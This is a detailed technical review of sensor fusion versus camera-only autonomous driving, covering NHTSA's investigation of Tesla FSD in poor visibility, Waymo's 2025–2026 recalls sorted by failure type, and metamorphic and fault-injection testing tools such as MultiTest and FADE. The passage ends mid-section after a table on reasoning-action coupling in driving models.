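Dolgov accepts part of Tesla's argument. In a 2026 talk reported by Electrek, he said that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or assisting a driver. But he said that for a car that must be much safer than a person, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

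He showed scenes in which the cameras were nearly useless but the lidar still worked, including a pedestrian beside a road in a Phoenix dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In another case, a tree branch stuck to a Waymo car and the wipers couldn't remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Fortune (2025) describes a similar presentation by Thirumalai, in which a robotaxi avoided a woman who was about to walk out from around a stopped bus into the robotaxi's path.

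Dolgov says the sensors are "not backups to each other", while Waymo's 2026 post describes their combined view as "redundant". The difference matters when calculating how much redundancy the car has. In the dust storm, the lidar usefully made up for the cameras, but it was the only sensor with a clear view, so a lidar fault at that moment would have left the car without one. The VLM relies on camera images, so it would have had almost nothing to work from.

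In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said that, in training, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. That is the right comparison, but Waymo hasn't published the results. The examples from its talks are no substitute, because Waymo picked the scenes and didn't say how often lidar added nothing or caused a mistake. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo promotes favour a company with its long head start.

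Waymo's own safety reports show far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, but they don't isolate the value of lidar either, because they cover the whole service, including its detailed maps, validation layer and choice of roads. Thirumalai says the maps are especially helpful in poor visibility, so they may account for some of the benefit that the company credits to its sensors.

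Tesla's driverless record is too short for a comparison. By August 2026, the company had reported 380,000 miles without a human driver. Even with no serious crashes over that distance, the record would rule out only rates above about one per 127,000 miles, with 95% confidence. Human drivers have serious crashes much less often than that.

More sensors don't help a car understand what it has measured. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, finds that neither camera-only cars nor cars that combine sensors reliably recognise unusual situations.

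### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed outside evidence on camera-only driving comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but requires a person to supervise it.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents.

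The suspected defect is that the system keeps relying on damaged input, the same failure that the corruption benchmarks produce artificially. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software didn't detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

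Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By its own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

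On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only sensing. The document isn't public, and its title doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers found. The agency also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

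NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused the system to miss more hazards. Any detector of bad images faces this trade-off, because raising its alarm threshold to avoid stopping for harmless haze also makes the car more likely to keep driving when its cameras can't see well. Without lidar or radar readings for comparison, the software has to judge image quality from the images alone.

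In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that the system can drive in a whiteout. NHTSA is concerned that drivers who believe such claims may not realise that their own attention is essential in fog or glare.

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires mileage, and NHTSA has asked for monthly figures in each driving mode. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the federal records further limit what the public can learn.

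The investigation also can't show that lidar would have prevented these crashes, since fog degrades lidar too. Tesla may have the closest thing to a direct test. NHTSA asked the company for any poor-visibility tests from before and after the move to cameras alone, and for comparisons between versions of the system. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the tests and the radar document. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

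## Hazards detected and then outweighed: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recall filings give the most precise public account of how its robotaxis fail on the road. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recalls involve no letters to owners or trips to a garage. The remedy is usually a software update, which Waymo has often installed before filing. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), dated May 2025, covers 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA, all the vehicles had been repaired by 26 December 2024.

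The events in these filings and in related investigations fall into three groups:

- **Not detected:** the software did not identify the hazard.
- **Detected but outweighed:** the software identified the hazard, or the possibility of one, and gave something else priority.
- **Unclear:** the public account fits either explanation, or neither.

A better sensor or detector can help with a missed hazard, but it does little when the software has identified the hazard and the car drives on anyway.

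### School buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. Waymo's software also has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The two rules coexisted for some time without this problem.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's description of what could happen next:

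1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus.
2. Because of the new prediction method, the software determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave moving out of the way priority over staying put.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

This failure can be explained without a sensor fault, because the car had already yielded and the software must therefore have identified the bus. The error began in prediction and affected the car's motion through a feature that had not caused trouble before. Such an error would be easy to miss in testing, because a new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about a stationary bus.

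The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then went past. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

Waymo also told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars drove past the buses. This is weak reassurance because a bus hides the children in front of it from both cameras and lidar, which is a reason to make traffic wait. The Austin school district complained about a recording in which a Waymo car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After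 School Bus Passing Problems*.

### After the school-bus fix

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo car without passengers passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, this time for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

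The car had detected a possible hazard and cautiously decided to wait, but a one-word answer from a human remote assistant overrode that decision. In effect, remote assistance is another language input to the car. The video evidence doesn't show how confident the software was about the bus before it asked for help. The November update mainly addressed a different mistake, in which the software gave priority to getting out of another vehicle's way. It also included other improvements around school buses, but they didn't prevent this event.

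On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. It had found that most of the reported school-bus incidents happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025.

That doesn't mean the fix had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Nearly 51 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query, perhaps 38 of them in term time. At a constant rate per school week, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the true share were 60%, the number per school week would have fallen by almost two-thirds, even though Waymo's fleet grew by nearly half. NHTSA has not given the exact share, and this estimate ignores any incidents from before mid-September. Even if the fix helped a lot, cars were still illegally passing school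 buses a year after the recall, and NHTSA also wants to know why.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo writes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The oldest of these systems were produced in March 2022, so the behaviour was probably not a recent regression like the one with the school buses.

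The word "potentially" makes this case hard to interpret. Standing water is difficult for both lidar and cameras, because it can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, and a camera records reflections on the surface but not the depth. The software therefore has to act on a probability. Suppose the expected harm of stopping on a fast road is 1, because another car might hit the robotaxi from behind, and the harm of driving into deep water is 20. The car should then stop whenever the probability of deep water is above 5%.

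The software might estimate the probability of deep water at 3% when the sensor data justify 50%, which is an error of perception. Or it might correctly estimate 50% but make an error of weighting, giving deep water a penalty of only 1.5. The expected penalty for driving on would then be 0.75, less than the penalty for stopping. In both cases the car detects possible flood water, slows down and keeps going, so an outside observer can't tell the two errors apart. Waymo's filing puts the event in the "detected but outweighed" group, but the cause could still be a poor probability estimate from the sensors.

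Waymo's interim remedy doesn't help explain the failure, because it only avoids the problem. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It was still developing a final remedy in May, and NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo recalled another 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 after its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two distinct groups of events.

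In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones. By Waymo's wording, these six belong in the "not detected" group, though the cameras may have recorded the signs clearly. The software could have failed to find the signs, read them, or connect them with the ramp ahead. Lidar would have helped little with the last two, since it ordinarily detects a sign's outline but not its meaning. Because the roadworks were planned in advance, a good schedule of closures could have kept the cars away without the sensors.

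On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo blames "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone, which leaves open whether the cars recognized the closure. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards, but avoiding one could lead a car into a closed lane. A car at 105 km/h needs about 60 metres to stop at a braking rate of 7 m/s², and sudden braking on a freeway risks a collision from behind. If a slow vehicle blocks the lane ahead and the gap between two cones is wide enough, the closed lane looks like free space. The software therefore has to treat the row of cones as a barrier, as well as avoiding each cone.

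The remedy addresses both problems Waymo had blamed by improving the software's recognition of construction zones and giving them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in such a zone, and it improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down without stopping was the defect in the flooding recall, but in a construction zone it gives the car more time to find a way out, though it doesn't keep the car from entering.

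Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction better and to let remote staff do more after a car enters a work zone. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all the affected vehicles had the new software. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the behaviour.

### November 2026: closed lanes and police officers

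The June remedy did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. These were probably the three cars that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported in a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

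In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

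On 11 November the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling the cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo can return only after showing that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, but continued its service on surface streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

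Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Both appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on one.

The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the recall followed a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update on 6 November.

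In the hand-signal case, a passing truck can hide the officer from the camera and lidar at the same time, so a second sensor doesn't help. The software has to store the officer's command and keep following it until the officer gives another. It is unclear from public accounts whether the software lost the command or kept it but let something else, such as a green light, override it.

### Sorting the events

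| Event | What the public account describes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, software before November 2024 | Cars could collide with them | Unclear |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Cars yielded, then moved to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Detected but outweighed |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Car stopped and asked, and a person gave the wrong answer | Detected but outweighed |
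| Flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Car detected possible deep water and slowed | Detected but outweighed |
| Six ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise the signs | Not detected |
| Seven entries between cones, 18 May 2026 | Wrong priority "and/or" no recognition | Unclear |
| Eleven closed-lane events, October and November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Car tried to pass the police vehicles | Unclear |
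| Officer's hand signals, November 2026 | Car obeyed, then the officer was hidden | Unclear |

A little more information could change how several of the unclear cases are classified. Chains are thin and return few lidar points, so a missed detection is plausible. For the closed lanes, Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", which suggests trouble with both recognition and response. Wilkins attributes the phrase to the DMV but links it to the recall filing.

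The traffic break fits none of the groups well. The car was manoeuvring around the police vehicles, so its software had almost certainly detected them, but it seems to have missed the meaning of their weaving. A VLM should help with this kind of scene, which resembles Waymo's example of the burning vehicle. Either Waymo's VLM wasn't involved, or it didn't recognise the manoeuvre, or the rest of the system didn't act on its output.

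Waymo wrote the descriptions in its filings, sometimes after only a few days of investigation, so the sorting is only as accurate as the company's early diagnosis.

### How strong is the link to fusion?

The three detailed filings, on school buses, flooding and freeway construction, leave the field for the cause blank, and none identifies the sensor fusion encoder or the VLM as the cause. Any link between these recalls and the way Waymo combines its sensors and language model is an inference.

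The inference rests on a similarity between the "outweighed" cases and Waymo's two-channel design. In those cases, the software had the relevant information but gave more weight to something else, and in the design a decoder resolves such conflicts. But besides weighing the two channels' views of a scene, the decoder has to balance progress, traffic law and the behaviour of other drivers, as the software in a car with a single camera would. The software in the school-bus recall also dates from August 2025, four months before Waymo published its description of the design, so it may have worked differently.

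Other explanations fit at least as well. Waymo attributes the school-bus failures to a change in prediction. A person's mistake led to the Austin case. Missing information about planned closures contributed to the Phoenix entries, and poor memory may explain the hand-signal collision. Waymo may also have chosen the wrong priorities when it trained or programmed its planner, in which case perfect sensor fusion would not have helped.

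Passing a stopped school bus is illegal, so Waymo's validation layer should reject any plan to do it. If that layer was already in the cars in autumn 2025, it either lacked a rule against this or relied on the same mistaken conclusion as the planner. Neither would be a fusion failure, but the second would show that the layer is less independent than its description suggests.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent during the school-bus investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. It also asked for further views of perception and planning where the video didn't explain the car's decision. The same material for the Bay Area entries would show where the error began. If the cones were missing from the list of detected objects, perception failed. If the software detected the cones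 but not the closure, it failed to interpret them. If it marked the lane as closed and the planned path still crossed into it, the weighting was wrong.

Waymo could also test this in simulation by replaying the entries into closed lanes with the other freeway hazard deleted. If the car then stayed out of the closed lane, that would suggest it had originally recognized the closure but given the other hazard more weight, whereas driving between the cones again would suggest it had failed to recognize the closure.

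### Crash rates and broken rules

Waymo answers criticism of these events by citing its own crash figures. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports the company's claim of about 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers (a 13-fold reduction) over more than 170 million miles. By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

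Waymo makes both comparisons itself. US companies have to report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, so outsiders can count the crashes, but the human rate is an estimate that depends on matching road types, cities and injury severity. An independent assessment would need to repeat that matching with its own choices. In November, NHTSA and the DMV acted on independent judgements of how the cars behave, but neither tested Waymo's crash comparison. The DMV acted on repeated entries into construction zones, and Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

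A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous than they are around construction zones, police officers and school buses. If such scenes made up 1% of its miles, and its serious crash rate were ten times the human rate there and 5% of the human rate elsewhere, its overall rate would be 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 10, or about 15% of the human rate. The company could truthfully advertise 85% fewer serious crashes, even though a road worker would have good reason to fear its cars. If the dangerous scenes made up only 0.1% of the miles, the advertised figure would be 94%.

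A crash rate also depends on luck and other people's reactions, since it doesn't count a worker who jumps clear of a car. The filings describe 24 freeway entries, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn, none of which led to a collision. But if each entry had a 12% chance of a collision, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 24. The record therefore can't rule out a risk that nobody would accept in a construction zone. The evidence is even weaker because the entries came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same site, so these are closer to a handful of independent trials than to 24.

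A rule violation shows that a car took a risk it shouldn't have taken, but not how large the risk was. Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In the Austin video, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the school-bus recall, but the filing gives no rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars. In its letter, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, investigators could calculate how often the cars break the rule, and compare that rate with the rates for human drivers and for the same fleet before the fix.

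Some events count in both records. The hand-signal recall followed a collision. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

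## Tests that build or break the inputs: MultiTest, FADE and metamorphic testing

Waymo's recalls dealt with failures that had already happened on public roads. Finding such failures earlier is difficult, partly because testers don't start with the correct answers for a new scene. Software testers call this lack of known answers the oracle problem. People have to draw a box around every car in a recording before anyone can score a detector on it, and a driving decision may have several acceptable answers.

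Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing two runs. The tester changes an input in a known way and states in advance how the output should change, or that it should stay the same. This statement is called a metamorphic relation. For example, if a detector reports four cars in a street scene and the tester adds a fifth on an empty stretch of road, the detector should report the same four cars and the new one. If it reports only four, it has missed the new car or lost one of the original four.

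Metamorphic testing can't reveal an error that occurs in both runs. For example, a detector that misses the same cyclist before and after the input is changed still passes the test.

### MultiTest: one car for two sensors

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied this relation to camera-lidar detectors in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, using a tool called MultiTest. The new car has to appear in both the image and the point cloud. If a tester added it only to the image, the lidar would still measure empty road there, and a fused detector might correctly ignore the car.

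MultiTest first chooses a realistic position for the new car. A segmentation network picks out the lidar points that belong to the road. The software joins these points into a surface and samples a position and heading on it. Older tools fitted a flat plane to the ground, which could put a car on the pavement or a median strip. MultiTest rejects a position if the new car would overlap anything already there.

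MultiTest then takes a 3D model from a library of 1,674 ordinary cars and renders it as both a point cloud and an image. For the point cloud, it traces virtual laser beams in the real scanner's pattern and records where each one first hits the model. It also drops a few points and adds small distance errors, as a real lidar would. For the image, the graphics program Blender renders the model in the same pose, using the real camera's calibration, and a network adjusts the colours to suit the scene's lighting.

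The new car also has to hide whatever is behind it, so MultiTest deletes the lidar points the car would block and lets it cover only the pixels of more distant objects. If a car already in the scene ends up more than 90% hidden, the tool stops counting it, because a system shouldn't be penalized for missing it.

Most placements are easy for a detector, so MultiTest searches for hard ones with a score:

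score = 0.5 × missed objects + 0.25 × false objects + 0.25 × worst position error

Missed and false objects count for more in the score when they are close. With a lidar range of 120 metres, for example, a missed car at 12 metres counts 0.9 and one at 60 metres counts 0.5. MultiTest adds up to three cars to each scene and tries up to five placements for each car. It keeps a placement only if the score rises, and adds each new car to the last scene it kept.

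The tool still relies on human labels for the original KITTI recordings, but it automatically labels each car it adds because it placed the car itself.

To check that the two renderings agreed, Gao and colleagues compared the added car's bounding box in the image with its point-cloud box projected into the image. The average intersection over union was 0.82, against 0.01 when they combined two older tools, one for images and one for point clouds.

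### What the added cars exposed

The team tested five detectors. CLOCs merges finished camera and lidar detections, EPNet merges learned features, and FConv uses boxes from the image to choose which part of the point cloud to search. SECOND uses only lidar, and Cascade R-CNN uses only the camera. The table gives average precision for cars, measured on 3D boxes for every detector except Cascade R-CNN, which draws 2D boxes in the image.

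| Detector | Original KITTI scenes | Scenes with added cars | Added cars, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | 89.4 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| EPNet | 89.5 | 75.5 | 80.9 |
| FConv | 90.4 | 58.0 | 82.7 |
| SECOND | 89.1 | 65.8 | 76.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 90.2 | 60.2 | 94.9 |

In a separate experiment that started from 200 scenes, the four 3D detectors averaged 108 missed cars, 50 false detections and 36 badly placed boxes. With random placement instead of the search, the averages were 72, 45 and 35. The search therefore mainly increased the number of missed cars, the error with the highest weight in its score. FConv missed 178 cars and EPNet 49. FConv can find a car in the point cloud only if the image detector has proposed it first, which may explain the gap.

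Guided search also beat random search in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026). Labelled images are scarce in underwater robotics.

For the retraining test, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes per detector, added 200 of them to its training data and tested it on the other 800. Average precision, taken over both 3D and image boxes, rose from 69.1 to 86.2. The team reports this 17-point rise as a 24% gain, which is relative to the original score.

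The gain is limited evidence of better performance on real roads. Retraining on randomly placed cars raised the average to 84.1, so the search for hard placements contributed only about two points. After retraining, Cascade R-CNN scored higher on generated scenes than it had on real ones, which suggests that it had partly learned what MultiTest's rendered cars look like. A test on real recordings of crowded streets would show how much of the improvement carries over to real roads.

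MultiTest also has the most trouble finding room for new cars on crowded streets. It managed to add three cars to about half of the scenes and six to about a quarter, so its tests are skewed towards emptier roads. It adds only cars, not pedestrians or cyclists, and it works on single frames, so the added cars can't move.

### FADE: the same drive with and without a fault

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* presents FADE, a tool that damages the sensor data of a complete driving system, Baidu Apollo, and records how the simulated car then drives. Corruption benchmarks usually report only detection scores, which don't show whether a missed car would change how the vehicle drives.

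FADE has 16 models of camera faults and eight of lidar faults. Eleven represent damage to the sensor itself, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked askew on a bumpy road. The other 13 represent outside causes, such as snow on the lens or pulses from another car's lidar. Each model has adjustable parameters. In the model for rain, for example, a pixel inside a streak becomes

new value = t × original value + (1 − t) × random noise

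where t is the streak's transparency. A pixel with a brightness of 200, behind a streak with a t of 0.6 and a noise value of 50, ends up at 140. The length, angle and position of the streaks also vary.

Every test compares two drives. FADE first runs Apollo through a scenario with healthy sensors. If Apollo breaks a safety rule, FADE sets the scenario aside. Otherwise it repeats the scenario with the fault and checks for four kinds of violation:

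- The car collides with something.
- It blocks or interrupts another road user.
- It speeds or runs a red light.
- It fails to reach the destination that it reached without the fault.

A genetic algorithm searches for harmful fault settings. It starts with a small random set of them, each a combination of values for the fault's parameters. It favours settings that bring the car closer to a collision than in the fault-free run or push it further from the fault-free path. If the shortest time to collision falls from 4 seconds without the fault to 1.5 seconds with it, the added risk is 2.5 seconds. The algorithm mixes the parameters of the best settings, changes a few at random and tests the results. It stops when the best four settings have stayed the same for three generations.

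### Violations in Apollo

The table gives the average number of safety violations per 100-scenario run, over ten runs. The first four columns show the camera faults, from most to least harmful.

| Camera fault | Violations | Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Colour shift | 9.4 | Turned sensor | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the processor | 33.3 | Ice | 2.7 | Displaced sensor | 90.6 |
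| Overexposure | 28.1 | Dust | 1.8 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Turned camera | 0.6 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Displaced camera | 0.6 | Crosstalk | 78.6 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 | Lens brightness change | 0.5 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Dirt inside the camera | 0.4 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops | 10.2 | Mist | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

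The mildest lidar fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault.

Lidar can make up for many camera faults, but not for a shift in colour. When a fault tinted the image red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the junction, holding up traffic. When the tint was yellow, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through.

The counts don't show how dangerous a typical fault is, because the genetic algorithm searches for the worst settings within each fault's range. The 95 for a turned lidar doesn't mean that half a degree of ordinary drift would cause a violation 95% of the time. Oddly, rain on both the lens and the lidar caused fewer violations (38.7) than a dirty lidar alone (85.8). The dirty-lidar fault also covers snow and mud, which probably block more of the laser light than rain does.

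FADE then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real car running Apollo. It chose five faults that had done a lot of harm in simulation and imitated each by hand, using cardboard boxes as other road users. For each fault, it picked ten simulated violations and repeated the selection five times.

| Fault | How the team imitated it | Violations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Paper over part of the lens | 60% |
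| Mud spots | Coloured confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Displaced lidar | Moved the mounting | 80% |
| Turned lidar | Changed the angle | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | Powerful torch aimed from above the front | 92% |

Overall, about three-quarters of the violations recurred, which is good support for the simulator. But the result covers only these five faults, and faults that seemed harmless in simulation have not been tested on the road.

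### What a paired run shows about propagation

Suppose a lidar has turned by two degrees. At 40 metres, it places a parked car 1.4 metres to one side, partly in Apollo's lane, and Apollo brakes. From that drive alone, an engineer can't tell whether the braking came from perception, a wrong prediction that the parked car would pull out, or an overcautious planner. In the paired run, with the lidar correctly aligned, Apollo drives past the same car. Nothing else differed, so the misalignment must have led to the braking.

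According to the FADE paper, earlier tests that injected camera faults lacked this check, so some of the violations they found might have happened without the faults. A single pair of runs could still mislead if two runs of the same simulation differ slightly by chance. FADE therefore attributes violations to a fault only if more than five of the fault's settings cause a violation in the same scenario.

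The comparison links the fault to the violation but doesn't show how one led to the other, because FADE judges violations from the vehicles' positions, speeds and headings. Apollo is modular, so engineers could also compare each module's output in the two runs. The first module whose output differs is where the fault took effect. An end-to-end network has few readable intermediate outputs, so for such a system the paired run may be the best evidence available.

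Pairing also misses some faults. FADE drops any scenario that Apollo already fails with healthy sensors, so it never counts a fault that turns a minor violation into a serious crash.

### AutoMT: relations from the traffic code

MultiTest's relation concerns detection, but traffic law is a natural source of relations for driving. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into tests. Each relation specifies a road type, a change to the scene and the expected response. Under the relation for red lights, for example, a car approaching a junction should slow down if the tester adds a red light at the roadside.

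Three language models each draft a relation for a rule, and a checking step keeps the most consistent draft. A vision-language model then describes a recorded scene so that the software can find a relation that fits it, because a rule about school zones doesn't apply on a motorway. An image editor makes the change specified in the relation, and a video model extends the edited picture into a one-second clip.

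The systems under test were six fairly simple networks that predict steering and speed from camera images, and none contained a language model. Depending on the network, they broke AutoMT's relations in 9% to 28% of the German tests and 12% to 22% of the Californian ones. They broke experts' handwritten relations less often, in 5% to 16% of the German tests and 9% to 16% of the Californian ones. AutoMT's tests contained 46 kinds of change to a scene, compared with nine for the experts', so variety may explain part of the difference.

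A higher violation rate is an advantage only if the violations are real. Liang and colleagues showed 118 of the test pairs to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's response was reasonable. The drivers agreed with about two-thirds of AutoMT's flags, and AutoMT missed about 39% of the responses they considered unsafe. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so their answers are a rough standard.

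### Changing the words

When a system takes language as input, testers can change the words as well as the scene. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) does this with robot arms controlled by VLAs. In one kind of relation, the arm's path should stay the same after a small change, which can be a synonym in the instruction, an extra object away from the target, or slightly different lighting. In the other kind, the path should change, for example when "don't" is added to the instruction or the target is moved.

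The team ran 9,320 such changes on five models in simulation, starting only from tasks that the robots had completed. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres between the paths, the relations flagged 1,991 cases that the ordinary check for task completion had passed. These failures included collisions, unsteady movements and needless detours.

These counts depend heavily on the tolerance. Valle and colleagues chose 10, 20 and 30 centimetres because those values were near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences they had measured. The robots broke the relations in 77%, 48% and 25% of tests at those tolerances, roughly what the choice of percentiles would produce by itself. Comparisons between relations are more informative. Even at the loosest tolerance, the extra object, which should have made no difference, caused the most violations in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task.

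### Changing the reasoning

The Alpamayo-R1 results did not show whether the written reasoning affects how the car drives. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by replacing the reasoning, keeping the images the same, and measuring how far the planned path moved.

Any change of wording can nudge a model's output, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures are average shifts in metres:

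| Model | Different decision | Reasoning from another scene | No reasoning | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

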